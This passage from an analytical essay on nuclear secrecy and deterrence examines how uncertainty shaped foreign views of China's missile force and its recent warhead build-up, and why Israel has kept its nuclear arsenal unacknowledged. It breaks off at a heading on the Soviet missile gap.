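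Vitaly Shlykov, a former officer who had overseen Soviet military intelligence estimates in the early 1970s, recalled that the Soviets did not fear China's nuclear potential and were more afraid of a long war. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov told Shevchenko in 1970 that a massive nuclear strike on China would mean world war, and that a limited one would lead to endless guerrilla fighting. Chinese leaders seem to have counted on this fear of a long war. When Zhou met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Beijing airport on September 11, 1969, he said that China would resist a preventive war "to the end", and did not mention nuclear retaliation. In October most of the top leaders left Beijing, and the defence minister, Lin Biao, put all the armed forces on alert. According to Wu, this is the only time China's nuclear forces have gone on alert.

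Wu uses the crisis as an example of uncertainty too small to deter. The evidence for Soviet intentions is thin, since much of it comes from a defector's memoir, and some of the threats may have been meant to frighten Beijing into negotiating. Shlykov's recollection also suggests that Soviet officers had almost no doubt about China's weapons, rather than a small doubt that they disregarded. The crisis therefore does not refute Hagerty's claim that a small doubt in the attacker's mind is enough to deter, but it does show that a few secret weapons will not necessarily create that doubt. Moscow held back because of China's territory and population, which were not secret.

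### Twenty-five slow missiles

In August 1971 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, told the National Security Council that the United States had no disarming capability against the Soviet Union, "but we do have some against China". Although "some" is a hedge, Wu reasonably takes the remark to mean that Washington did not yet believe China could retaliate.

China had begun deploying a better missile, the DF-3, three months earlier. Its propellant could be stored, so it needed no fixed base. Otherwise it was poorly suited to surviving an attack. It travelled with a long train of trucks, and crews could fill its tanks only after standing it upright, so a launch took at least four hours to prepare. With a range of 2,650 kilometres, it could reach many Soviet cities and the American bases in the Philippines, but not the United States.

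By about 1974 China had some 25 of them. That year an American intelligence estimate found that the Chinese force still had vulnerabilities but had "achieved a measure of survivability through concealment, mobility, and hardening". It credited China with "a modest but credible nuclear retaliatory capability against the USSR". Wu knows of no earlier American estimate with this conclusion.

The arithmetic helps explain why such a bad missile could make so much difference. If an attacker had a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of 25 missiles, and their fates were independent, it would have only a 7 per cent chance of destroying them all. To be 95 per cent sure of destroying them all, it would need a 99.8 per cent chance against each one. Even a slow missile could deny an attacker that confidence if it might be in any of several valleys.

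However, the estimate was an American judgement about a danger to the Soviet Union. Wu had no access to Soviet intelligence estimates from the period. He relies on Viktor Stefashin, a Russian military scholar who wrote in 1994 that China had created substantial nuclear forces only in 1974. The two dates match, but their agreement is weak evidence of what Soviet leaders thought at the time.

### The ten-year gap

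China's leaders were much less impressed by their missiles. Zhou warned that the missile force could become an "empty shell". Until the end of the Cultural Revolution, all but a very few regiments needed technicians from industry or the test ranges to launch a missile. The force's first launch without them came in March 1977, when one regiment fired an old missile that was about to leave service. Every year, when recruits replaced experienced soldiers, the force could not operate its missiles for about six months. Commanders did not fix this until around 1980. In 1978 Deng still described China's weapons as a few symbolic atomic bombs and relied on people's war to keep the Soviets out.

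The force went on regular combat duty in 1984, with about 110 DF-3s, eight longer-range DF-4s and two DF-5s. Articles and speeches claiming that China could strike back followed over the next few years. Wu therefore dates the change in Chinese opinion to about ten years after the change abroad. He explains that foreign intelligence analysts could see that China had deployed a missile but found it very hard to tell whether the crew could fire it, so they cautiously assumed that it worked.

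China's adversaries had a fair idea of how many missiles China had and some idea of how hard these would be to find, but they overestimated the chance that surviving weapons would be used. For about a decade, secrecy gave China some of the deterrent value of trained crews before it had them. This is the best evidence in China's history that secrecy can substitute for capability.

Secrecy could make up for poor training, but not for the lack of a mobile missile. China was just as secretive in 1969 as in 1974, yet foreign opinion changed only when the mobile DF-3 arrived.

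No one tested the deterrent. By 1974 Washington was courting Beijing as a counterweight to Moscow and had little reason to attack it, and the Soviet Union still had to consider the prospect of endless guerrilla war. An intelligence estimate that a country could retaliate also does not show what risk a president or a general secretary would have accepted. Wu's evidence shows how much uncertainty it took for others to believe China could retaliate, but not how much it would have taken to stop a determined attacker.

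Chinese opinion is also hard to date. Zhang Aiping, the general who in 1981 called nuclear weapons one of China's two weak points, had spent years in charge of military technology and may have been seeking funding.

If China was bluffing, the bluff was fragile. A single informant in a missile regiment could have told Moscow about the months when nobody could operate the missiles, and the whole force would have lost its protection at once.

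### How much doubt is enough

Three positions on China's force have dominated the argument since. Avery Goldstein, an American political scientist, argued in 2000 that even a weak force like China's could deter by making an attacker doubt that it would destroy the whole force. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2006 that the United States could disarm China and could use that ability to apply political pressure. Blair and Yali (2006), who criticized this thesis, reported that the two professors expected a decisive American advantage to last a decade or more, partly because China's arsenal was so small and vulnerable. Wu rejects both positions. He says that Lieber and Press assume American intelligence is perfect, and that Goldstein assumes any amount of uncertainty is enough to deter, when there may be too little.

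Much of this disagreement is about how likely an American attack was to destroy each Chinese missile, and how small a chance of retaliation would deter the attacker. Until 2007, about 20 DF-5s made up most of what China could fire at the continental United States. If an attack had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of them, and the chances were independent, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one survived. At 99 per cent, the chance of a survivor would fall to 18 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent to 2 per cent. Nobody outside the American government could know which figure was nearest the truth, and perhaps nobody inside it could either. An attacker deterred by a 5 per cent chance of retaliation would hold back if the chance of destroying each missile were 95 or 99 per cent, even if only a third of surviving missiles could be launched. An attacker who would accept any chance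 below 25 per cent would hold back only in the 95 per cent case, and then only if at least about three in ten survivors could be launched.

Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to assess how well China could have retaliated against the Soviet Union in 1984 and against the United States in 2000 and 2010. Wu found that China's ability to retaliate "has been and remains far from assured". The force went on combat duty in 1984, and China's leaders became confident in their deterrent when, by Western standards, they still could not count on retaliating. Wu concludes that China's criterion for effective deterrence is very low. According to the Center for Global Security Research (2019) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which summarised a talk on the same model, the United States was very unlikely to push China's deterrent back below its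 2010 level.

That forecast depends on how well forces can be hidden from an attacker trying to find them. Lieber and Press have since argued that more accurate weapons and better sensors are making arsenals everywhere easier to destroy. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a paper on autonomous systems and AI in nuclear strategy, replies that sensor data would have to be accurate, plentiful and quick enough to guide a strike. It adds that even a small chance that one weapon would survive might deter the attempt. But Wu warns against taking too much comfort from the coalition's failure to find Iraq's mobile Scuds in 1991, because American intelligence puts far more effort into watching China's missiles in peacetime than it ever put into watching Iraq's.

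China could not solve the problem by putting missiles on submarines, as Britain and France had. Wu (2011), in *Survivability of China's Sea-Based Nuclear Forces*, found that China's second-generation missile submarine, the Type 094, was noisy and vulnerable even in shallow water. The first-generation boat had reportedly never made a deterrent patrol.

American policy also kept the threshold in doubt. Talmadge (2019) observes in *China and Nuclear Weapons* that the United States has long been unwilling to acknowledge that it and China are vulnerable to each other. Glaser and Fetter (2016) describe Washington's main choice as whether to preserve a capability for *damage limitation*, which means destroying enough of China's force to meaningfully reduce the harm it could do in an all-out retaliation. If an attacker with that aim thinks war is coming anyway, it may strike even though it expects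 a few missiles to survive, because a few would do less harm than many. A force that relies on the survival of one or two missiles may then fail to deter the attack.

### More warheads since 2019

Since about 2019 China has built weapons faster than at any time in its history. Zhang puts the stockpile at about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, estimated about 620 in January 2026, according to Business Standard's *What China's nuclear turn means for India*. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in July, gives approximately 600, with more in production. In its December 2025 report, the Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030. The table adds the Pentagon's earlier counts, from Cheng's *Continuity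 and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2025), and a longer-range American projection from the Atlantic Council's *Deterrence in a two-peer world requires prudence*.

| Date | Warheads | Estimate by | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 290 | Zhang | Zhang |
| 2020 | 200 | Pentagon | Cheng |
| 2024 | 600 | Pentagon | Cheng |
| January 2026 | about 620 | SIPRI | Business Standard |
| July 2026 | about 600 | *Bulletin* | Kristensen and colleagues |
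| 2030 (projected) | more than 1,000 | Pentagon | Business Standard |
| 2035 (projected) | potentially 1,500 | United States government | Atlantic Council |

Current estimates of China's arsenal agree quite well, but earlier estimates differ enough that the arsenal has either doubled or tripled, depending on which earlier figure one uses.

Most of the new construction is in the open. In 2021 outside analysts discovered three fields with some 320 missile silos in the desert, at Yumen, near Hami and near Ordos. The locations of these silos are known, unlike those of the hidden silos that Wu described in 2013, but outsiders don't know how many contain missiles. According to Business Standard, the Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100, but satellite analysts have not confirmed this. If about 100 were loaded and an attacker could not tell which, it would have to aim at all 320,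 or about three silos for each missile. Whether or not China intends it, this would be a modest version of the MX plan, which had 23 shelters for each missile.

China has also become more willing to show its weapons. At a parade on September 3, 2025, it displayed land-based, submarine-launched and air-launched nuclear missiles together for the first time, with Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un standing beside Xi Jinping. Foreign governments can learn from a parade that a missile exists, but not where it is kept or whether its crew can fire it. China's experience in the 1970s gives it some reason to think that this is enough to deter them. On July 6, 2026, it went further and fired a missile from a submarine to a distance of more than 7,200 kilometres. Kristensen and colleagues believe it was a JL-2, which had not been tested at its full range before.

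Zhang attributes the build-up to a change of adversary. On this account, China designed its 1980s force to hit Soviet cities, and once the force could do so, China stopped expanding it and producing material for weapons. China had almost no ability to retaliate against the United States, which was then close to being an ally. After 2011 Beijing came to regard the United States as its main adversary, and it settled the size of the new force during the military reforms of 2015 and 2016. It mainly worried that American strikes and missile defences together might leave it unable to retaliate.

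Missile defences matter a great deal to a country that expects to have only a few surviving warheads. If it launches three in retaliation and interceptors stop each one with probability 0.8, the chance that at least one gets through is about 49 per cent. With 30 warheads it is 99.9 per cent, assuming that the defender has enough interceptors and that each shot is independent. In 2011 Wu calculated that Chinese missiles would face three layers of American defence once a new ship-based interceptor entered service. Two years earlier Li Bin and Nie Hongyi thought that cheap countermeasures could still protect China's ability to retaliate, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' summary of their work, *An Investigation of China* (2009). China's leaders evidently chose a more expensive approach.

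China has chosen two of the routes to assured retaliation that Wu said in 2013 did not apply to it. One is to have many more weapons. The other is to launch silo missiles on warning of an attack, a capability that the Pentagon says China has begun to build. Cheng also thinks China is probably adopting this launch-on-warning posture. If the warning worked, China would not need to hide its silos. However, it might launch on a false alarm.

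Zhang and Wu agree about much of the history but disagree about the standard China set for its ability to retaliate. Wu says Chinese leaders were content with uncertain retaliation. Zhang says they have long demanded "a reliable capacity to strike back", which the old force provided against Moscow but could no longer provide against Washington. The missile force's problems in the 1970s fit Wu's account better, since leaders who insisted on reliability are unlikely to have stored the warheads apart from the missiles. But the build-up is hard to explain if Chinese leaders still think a little uncertainty about retaliation is enough to deter an attack.

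Survival may not be the only motive. According to Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*, the China scholar Tong Zhao believes that China built up its arsenal largely because Beijing was convinced that apparent Chinese weakness was inviting American assertiveness. If so, China wanted to change American behaviour in general, and doubt about what would survive a first strike would not have done that. Others quoted by Cheng point to a possible war over Taiwan, in which a larger arsenal might discourage the United States from intervening or from using a small nuclear weapon. Cheng thinks that Xi's reasons are a mystery to Western observers, and perhaps to Chinese officials too.

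Zhang's explanation is most persuasive for the launch-on-warning programme and the timing. It is less convincing on the scale, because a force of more than 1,000 warheads would also suit a country seeking status or coercive power. Under either explanation, China has stopped relying on a small hidden force to deter the United States.

### Worst-case estimates abroad

Secrecy has also led some foreigners to imagine a far bigger arsenal than China had. In 2011 Phillip Karber, a professor at Georgetown University, suggested that the tunnels might conceal thousands of warheads, and a retired Russian general, Viktor Yesin, made a similar claim. Wu responded by calculating how many warheads China could make from its estimated stock of 1.8 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium and 16 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. If a warhead takes 4 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium, China had enough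 plutonium for 450 warheads and uranium for 640. Wu assumed that half the material was kept in reserve and arrived at 200 to 300 warheads. Even 2,000 warheads would have needed 8 tonnes of plutonium, more than four times the estimated stock.

This answered Karber well, because China could hide missiles in tunnels but would still need plutonium for their warheads. It is less reliable as an upper limit on the arsenal, because it depends on how much plutonium each warhead uses, which China keeps secret. At 4 kilograms each, today's 620 warheads would need almost 2.5 tonnes, not counting any reserve, so either the stock is bigger than Wu thought or the warheads use less. Zhang says that fissile material limits the build-up less than people often assume, while the Hindustan Times' *Nuclear-arms control is on hold until China catches up* reports that experts think China has barely enough plutonium,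 and too little enriched uranium, for about 1,780 warheads.

Some American analysts were predicting a Chinese "sprint to parity" well before the build-up began. UCS, which counted about 155 warheads available for China's land-based missiles in 2010, thought this prediction vastly overstated the changes then under way.

Even true information does not always reduce uncertainty. A 2004 Chinese military textbook on nuclear missile operations was classified as secret but ended up in several American university libraries. The political scientist Thomas Christensen was disturbed by its passages on lowering the nuclear threshold. Wu replied that Christensen had mistranslated a defensive term and left out a sentence showing that the passage was about announcing targets. Another American analyst decided that the book must be a deception because it matched China's official policy so closely.

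Outsiders now guess at China's intentions as much as its numbers. Cheng writes that the lack of transparency has led some American officials to assume the worst, including that China has dropped its promise never to use nuclear weapons first and is seeking parity with the United States. She considers both possible but unlikely. In 2021 the commander of American nuclear forces, Admiral Charles Richard, called the build-up a "strategic breakout". The Atlantic Council writes that whether the existing American force is large enough now depends partly on unresolved questions about China's plans.

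In the 1970s China benefited when foreigners overestimated its arsenal. Overestimation is more dangerous now, because the United States treats China as a rival that will be stronger in ten years. In the decision rule, secrecy may raise p, the chance of retaliation that an attacker expects, but it also raises W, the harm the attacker expects from leaving China alone. An American government that assumes the worst will also want more missile defences and more weapons able to destroy silos. Zhang expects these defences and weapons to determine how far China's build-up goes, so the American response may cancel part of what China gains by secrecy.

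The Wire China's *Why China's Nuclear Ambitions are Worrying the World* (2026) reported in March that Beijing was still resisting commitments to transparency. A summit of Xi, Putin and Trump in Shenzhen on November 19 produced only a vague promise of dialogue on nuclear risks. The Hindustan Times article argues that China will refuse real negotiations until it has caught up.

China could probably safely disclose more than it does. Knowing the total would help an attacker much less against some 600 warheads on several kinds of missile, submarine and aircraft than it would have against 20 missiles. A published ceiling like Britain's would reveal no locations and would give foreign governments less reason to plan for thousands of warheads that may not exist.

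## Israel's refusal to confirm or deny its nuclear weapons

Outside experts agree that Israel has had nuclear weapons since the late 1960s, but no Israeli government has ever confirmed or denied it, a policy Israelis call *amimut*, or ambiguity. Israel has never openly tested a weapon, whereas even secretive China announced its first test and parades its missiles. Israel has also stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement by which most states renounced nuclear weapons. Almost nobody doubts that Israel has the weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026) counts it among nine nuclear-armed states, and Avner Cohen, the leading historian of the Israeli programme, called his 2010 book on it *The Worst-Kept Secret*.

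Other countries can therefore know about a nuclear force that its owner doesn't acknowledge. If a neighbour is 99 per cent sure that Israel has nuclear weapons, its remaining doubt lowers its estimate of the chance of nuclear retaliation by only a hundredth. Any deterrent effect of uncertainty must come from what outsiders don't know, such as how many weapons Israel has, where they are and when it would use them.

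### The pledge not to "introduce" nuclear weapons

Israel began building a reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, with French help in the late 1950s. American officials came to suspect its purpose and pressed for inspections. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Secret U.S.-Israel Memorandum of Understanding on Arms Sales*, the two governments signed a secret memorandum on March 10, 1965, in which the United States agreed to sell Israel tanks directly for the first time and Israel pledged not to be the first country to introduce nuclear weapons into the region. Israeli governments have repeated the pledge ever since.

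The meaning of Israel's pledge not to be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East depends on the word "introduce". According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, told Israel's foreign minister in 1966 that the pledge might still permit something like "eight months of pregnancy". Israel secretly assembled its first nuclear devices on the eve of the Six-Day War of June 1967, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents.

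The American and Israeli governments argued about what it meant to "introduce" nuclear weapons in November 1968, while negotiating the sale of American F-4 Phantom jets (Burr and Cohen 2014). Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defence, said that a state introduced nuclear weapons once it had all the physical components of one. The Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, said that in his personal view it required a nuclear test or an official public acknowledgement. They never agreed, and each government reserved its own interpretation in the letters that completed the sale. Under Rabin's interpretation, Israel could build any number of bombs and still keep its promise, as long as it never tested or announced one. The pledge also leaves Israel free to use nuclear weapons first, as Libnanews' *Israeli nuclear* points out.

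### The understanding between Nixon and Meir

By early 1969 Warnke thought that Israel had effectively become a nuclear state, and several senior officials in the new Nixon administration wanted to stop it. That July Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told the president that by the end of 1970 Israel would probably have 24 to 30 French missiles, ten of them with nuclear warheads, according to The Washington Times (2009). David Packard, the deputy secretary of defence, warned that failing to press Israel would involve the United States in "a conspiracy with Israel". He wanted Israel to sign the NPT and promise not to possess nuclear weapons, and he was willing to hold up arms deliveries if it refused. Nixon would not withhold the Phantoms, so Packard and Elliot Richardson of the State Department had no leverage when they put their questions to Rabin on July 29.

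Nixon settled the matter alone with Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, on September 26, 1969. No record of what they agreed has been found. When officials asked for the minutes to carry out the president's wishes, Kissinger wrote on the request that he had never seen any. Historians have had to infer the terms from what happened next, and the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) concludes that Meir promised not to test nuclear weapons, declare them or make them visible.

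Washington then stopped asking Israel about its nuclear weapons. The State Department's *Israel's Nuclear Program* (1969), a memorandum to Nixon, records that Richardson had wanted an assurance that "not introduce" meant "not possess". Kissinger settled for a private statement that Israel would not become a nuclear power. In February 1970 Rabin told him that Israel did not intend to sign the NPT. The White House ended the annual American visits to Dimona but did not tell lower-level officials, and in June 1970 one of them was still trying to schedule the next visit. In 1975 the State Department refused to tell Congress that it was certain Israel had the bomb.

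Kissinger wrote in a draft memorandum of July 1969 that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". He suggested that the United States' real aim might be to keep Israel's weapons from becoming "an established international fact". The silence has been a joint American and Israeli policy since then.

### What outsiders know and what they don't

In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave photographs and details of the plant to the *Sunday Times* of London, which estimated that Israel had made more than 100 warheads. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. American intelligence had been convinced for more than a decade that the weapons existed, but Vanunu's evidence shifted the public argument from whether Israel had the bomb to how many bombs it had.

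Israel's official position has not changed, and its military censors still require the country's media to attribute any mention of the weapons to foreign sources. In November 2023 the government suspended a minister, Amichai Eliyahu, after he called for dropping what amounted to a nuclear bomb on Gaza. SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* treats such remarks as rare examples of senior officials seeming to acknowledge the arsenal.

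The size of Israel's arsenal is still uncertain. In November 2026 Hans Kristensen and Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists estimated it at about 90 warheads, the same as in 2021, according to The National's *Ageing reactor, six submarines and 50 missiles* (2026). Their figure is lower than the one the *Sunday Times* printed forty years earlier. By the start of 2025 Israel may have accumulated 800 to 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, enough for 160 to 250 warheads at 4 to 5 kilograms each. Horovitz, in *Israel has some 90 nuclear bombs*, describes these as bombs Israel could build in addition to the 90, but the calculation uses the whole stock, including the 360 to 450 kilograms that 90 warheads would take. Kristensen and Knight-Boyle think that Israel keeps some plutonium in reserve and that its missiles and aircraft limit how many warheads it needs, as Israel National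 News' *Study* reports. That is a sensible inference, but an enemy who distrusted it could not rule out an arsenal twice as large. The larger arsenal would make little difference to deterrence, because even ten warheads could destroy the largest cities of any neighbour.

Outsiders know more about the missiles than about the warheads. According to The National's summary of the study, Israel has up to 50 Jericho missiles and 25 to 50 mobile launchers at one base, Sdot Micha in central Israel. One or two squadrons of F-16s probably have a nuclear role. The researchers believe the warheads lie disassembled in underground facilities away from the air bases. Outsiders don't know how quickly crews could assemble the warheads and disperse the launchers. In a surprise attack, Israel would have the same problem as China, which also stores its warheads separately.

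Submarines could give Israel a force that survives a first strike, if they carry nuclear weapons. Israel has six German-built Dolphin-class boats based near Haifa. The newest, INS *Drakon*, was leaving Germany in September 2026. Some experts think that Israel has fitted the boats with nuclear cruise missiles. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation finds no solid evidence of this. It adds that even if the submarines can carry nuclear weapons, this would not prove that Israel could keep one at sea continuously, as Britain and France aim to do. An attacker therefore has to allow for a hidden force at sea that may not exist. This is the clearest case of Israel benefiting from real doubt, but it benefits only because the attacker can see that the submarines exist.

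The conditions under which Israel would use nuclear weapons are the most obscure. Israel has never issued an explicit nuclear threat. SIPRI cites evidence that it would have considered using nuclear weapons in 1967 if it had feared defeat, but Israel's enemies, and to some extent its allies, can only guess what would count as approaching defeat today.

### What the silence is for

In 1964, before Israel had a bomb, President Johnson proposed to reassure Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, that the Americans had concluded Dimona was peaceful. Johnson expected this to discourage a regional conflict. Israel's prime minister, Levi Eshkol, said it was far better to keep Nasser guessing, according to a copy of declassified material in the Jewish Virtual Library. Johnson's concern had some basis, since in 1966 Nasser publicly threatened a preventive war if Israel built nuclear weapons. Like China's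 secrecy today, doubt about Dimona may have raised W, the harm from leaving Israel alone, as well as p.

Once Israel had the weapons, staying silent about them became more useful in dealing with Washington. Geronik (2018) notes that American law requires sanctions on countries that acquire nuclear weapons, yet Israel receives more American aid than any other country. Geronik hypothesizes that ignoring the arsenal lets the United States stay committed to Israel's security without a formal pact. An Israeli announcement would force an American president to either sanction an ally or openly exempt it.

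Israel's silence also spares neighbouring governments some embarrassment. An Arab leader who only suspects that Israel has the bomb can let the matter rest, but an official announcement would lead people at home to demand a response. In a 2026 *Foreign Policy* article summarised by the Iranian news agency ABNA, Yonatan Touval of Mitvim, an Israeli foreign policy institute, argued that the policy was meant to reduce the political and diplomatic pressure that a declared advantage would have brought on Israel. He added that it was never meant to deceive Israel's enemies, who had treated the country as a nuclear power for years.

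Hiding a missile makes an attack on it less likely to succeed, whereas refusing to announce it is supposed to make its existence easier for others to live with, which lowers W and leaves p almost unchanged. Under both Geronik's explanation and Touval's, Israel would have the same reasons for silence even if every government in the region knew exactly how many warheads it had.

It is unclear how far the policy has restrained the neighbours. Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran all pursued nuclear programmes that alarmed outsiders, but Egypt, the most powerful Arab state, joined the NPT. A declared Israeli arsenal might have driven more of them towards the bomb or made no difference. The pressure to proliferate remains. In July 2026 a deal that would let Saudi Arabia enrich uranium was awaiting American approval, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 7/21/26* (2026).

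### The deterrent record from 1973 to the wars with Iran

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on October 6, 1973, six years after it assembled its first nuclear devices. The weapons had not deterred a large conventional war, but both attackers were fighting mainly for land that Israel had captured in 1967. Egypt wanted to cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of the Sinai, and Syria wanted the Golan Heights. Neither sent its army into Israel's pre-1967 territory, and some writers attribute that restraint to Israel's nuclear weapons.

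Egypt had a simpler reason to stop near the canal. Its troops would lose the cover of their anti-aircraft missiles if they went much further, and when they did advance, on October 14, the Israelis beat them badly. Arnan Azaryahu, a ministerial aide, told Avner Cohen in an interview that on the second day of the war the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, proposed preparing a nuclear demonstration and Meir refused. If she would not prepare even a demonstration when Israel's lines were breaking, Egyptian planners could reasonably expect to take part of the Sinai without nuclear retaliation. Fear of the bomb may have ruled out a more ambitious invasion, but it isn't needed to explain what the Egyptians did.

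In January and February 1991 Iraq fired about 40 missiles at Israel, including some aimed at Dimona. Saddam Hussein hoped that Israel would retaliate and that Arab members would then leave the American-led coalition that was bombing Iraq. A threat of conventional retaliation is a poor deterrent against someone who wants to be attacked. Israel held back under American pressure.

None of the missiles that hit Israel carried chemical agents, although Iraq had chemical warheads. This is the best evidence in the three cases that Israel's nuclear weapons deterred something, but it is weak. The United States had also threatened Iraq with severe retaliation if it used chemical weapons, and Tariq Aziz, Iraq's wartime foreign minister, later told the United Nations' chief weapons inspector that Baghdad had understood this as a nuclear threat. Iraq did not use chemical weapons against coalition troops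 either, and an Israeli deterrent can hardly explain that.

Iran first attacked Israel directly from its own territory in April 2024, with more than 300 drones and missiles, after an Israeli strike killed Iranian generals in Damascus. In October it fired about 180 ballistic missiles. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran, and Iran responded with more than 500 ballistic missiles over twelve days. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, and Iran again struck Israel, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported in March.

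Israel's nuclear weapons deterred none of these attacks, although Iran had no nuclear weapons and believed that Israel did. Iran's failure to destroy Israel is not evidence that the weapons deterred something worse, because Iran had no means of destroying it. Iran's relative caution in 2024 could as easily have come from fear of Israeli and American air power, which did it great damage in the following two years. The last three years give very little support to the suggestion in JURIST's *Iran, Israel, and the Risks of Nuclear War* (2026) that nuclear weapons could substantially help Israel deter non-nuclear enemies.

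These cases also provide almost no evidence about first-strike uncertainty, because Egypt, Iraq and Iran could all assume that Israel's weapons would survive but doubted that Israel would use them in response to a limited attack. Even with a 99 per cent chance of survival, a 1 per cent chance of use makes p, the chance of nuclear retaliation, only about 1 per cent. Doubling the number of warheads or hiding them better could not have raised it noticeably.

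### Maoz's criticism and the replies

Well before Iran's direct attacks, the Israeli strategist Zeev Maoz rejected the widespread belief that nuclear ambiguity had deterred an all-out Arab attack for more than thirty years. In *The Mixed Blessing of Israel's Nuclear Policy*, he instead credited Israel's conventional forces and its leaders' growing willingness to negotiate after 1973. He also argued that the policy sped up the conventional arms race in the Middle East and encouraged a regional race for weapons of mass destruction. He wanted Israel to give up its weapons as part of a regional zone free of them.

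Louis René Beres, an American political scientist who has long written about Israeli nuclear strategy, replied in The Jewish Press (2004) that Maoz had ignored the whole history of Arab hostility to Israel. Beres also pointed to Arab and Iranian violations of international obligations, above all Iran's pursuit of nuclear weapons while it was a party to the NPT. This is a serious objection to a disarmament treaty with such governments, but it doesn't answer Maoz's historical claim, because tanks and aircraft could have deterred even hostile and untrustworthy enemies.

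Defenders of the arsenal have a better answer to the historical claim. If Arab governments knew that threatening Israel's survival could bring a nuclear response, they would not have planned to do so, and historians would find only plans for limited wars. The limited Arab aims in 1973 fit this argument as well as they fit Maoz's account. It is especially hard to choose between the two because Israel assembled its first nuclear devices and won an overwhelming conventional victory within weeks of each other in 1967. From then on, both Israel's nuclear weapons and its conventional strength gave Arab governments good reason not to launch an all-out attack.

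The evidence from Israel's wars better supports Maoz's view that the bomb did not achieve what its supporters claim. His claim about the arms race is harder to assess, and it is mainly an argument against having the weapons. Given that Israel has them, keeping quiet about them may have slowed the race.

### Disclosure or continued silence

Others want Israel to keep its nuclear weapons and acknowledge them. In *Israeli Nuclear Deterrence* (1982), the Israeli strategist Shai Feldman argued that an open deterrent would protect Israel well enough for it to withdraw from territory captured in 1967. He thought hostile governments could understand a declared threat more reliably than a hint, and that both sides could then adjust to it.

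Beres has long favoured "selective nuclear disclosure", which means revealing enough to persuade an enemy that the force would survive a first strike and penetrate the enemy's defences, while withholding the rest. The idea resurfaced in June 2026. The BESA Center (2026), an Israeli research institute, published a call for Israel to move towards such disclosure promptly but in steps, even though Iran still had no nuclear weapons. Modern Diplomacy's *Israeli Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argued for a force that enemies could see was safe from a first strike and able to penetrate their defences, with submarines as a visible part.

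Disclosure of this kind might raise an enemy's estimate of how many weapons would survive. Iran's leaders had no reason to doubt that Israel's weapons would survive when they fired conventional missiles at Israel, and knowing more about the submarines would not have convinced them that Israel would destroy a city in response to an attack on an air base. The argument for disclosure becomes much stronger if Iran or another enemy acquires nuclear weapons. Because Israel is small and all its known Jericho missiles are at one base, a nuclear-armed enemy might consider a disarming strike. Israel would then have good reason to show that some of its weapons were at sea.

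The case for continued silence is that an announcement would risk American sanctions and give Israel's neighbours a reason to demand nuclear weapons of their own, while telling its enemies only what they already believe. Most Israeli governments have found this persuasive. The military journalist Ze'ev Schiff once said that the policy deserved the Israel Security Prize.

Israel can also send a deterrent signal without announcing anything. Its submarines have occasionally sailed through the Suez Canal in recent years, which Kristensen and Knight-Boyle interpret as a deterrent signal to Iran. During the 2026 war, one surfaced off the coast, and the army reportedly called this routine and cleared a photograph for publication. The photograph would show Iran that the submarine was at sea, but not what it carried. For now, such signals seem better than a formal declaration because they add to Iran's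 doubts without creating a legal problem in Washington.

The wars with Iran have nevertheless made American silence harder to maintain. In May 2026 thirty Democratic members of Congress, led by Joaquin Castro, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio for details of Israel's nuclear capability, complaining that the United States was fighting alongside a country whose possible nuclear programme it refused to acknowledge. The State Department referred them to the Israeli government. Castro has also raised concerns about how little is known of Israel's nuclear red lines and what escalation might mean for American forces in the region. Doubt about when Israel would use the weapons may help deter its enemies, but it has no obvious benefit for an ally.

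At a House hearing in June, Rubio went further than American officials normally do. "I think most of the world assesses that they do," he said of Israel's nuclear weapons, and added that Israel had never publicly acknowledged having them, according to Al-Ahed News, a Hezbollah outlet relaying a CNN report. Soha, a Vietnamese news site, carries much the same remark in translation. Touval gives another example. David Sacks, a White House adviser, had raised the possibility of Israel using nuclear weapons if the war widened, and President Trump then said publicly that it never would. Anyone in Tehran who believed Trump had less reason to fear Israel's weapons, since doubt about their use was the only doubt that could have restrained Iran.

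Touval warns that the world may come to treat Israel as an open nuclear power, and that Israel would then lose the advantages of silence without choosing to. That has not happened yet. According to The National, official American policy was unchanged in November 2026, and Rubio's remark was not a formal acknowledgement. But the silence has depended on Washington since 1969, and support for Israel there is weakening. Vice President JD Vance named the relationship with Israel as one reason for the Republicans' losses in the November midterm elections.

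## The Soviet missile gap and Iraq's missing weapons

From 1957 to 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed to have a large force of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) when he had almost none. In the years before 2003 Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq refused to remove all doubt about whether it had chemical and biological weapons, though it no longer had them. Both governments used secrecy to hide weakness, whereas Israel has kept quiet about weapons that nearly everyone believes it has. Khrushchev's bluff worked until American satellites photographed his launch sites. The doubt about Iraq lasted until 2003, when the United States used it as one of its grounds for war.

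### Khrushchev's claims and four launchers

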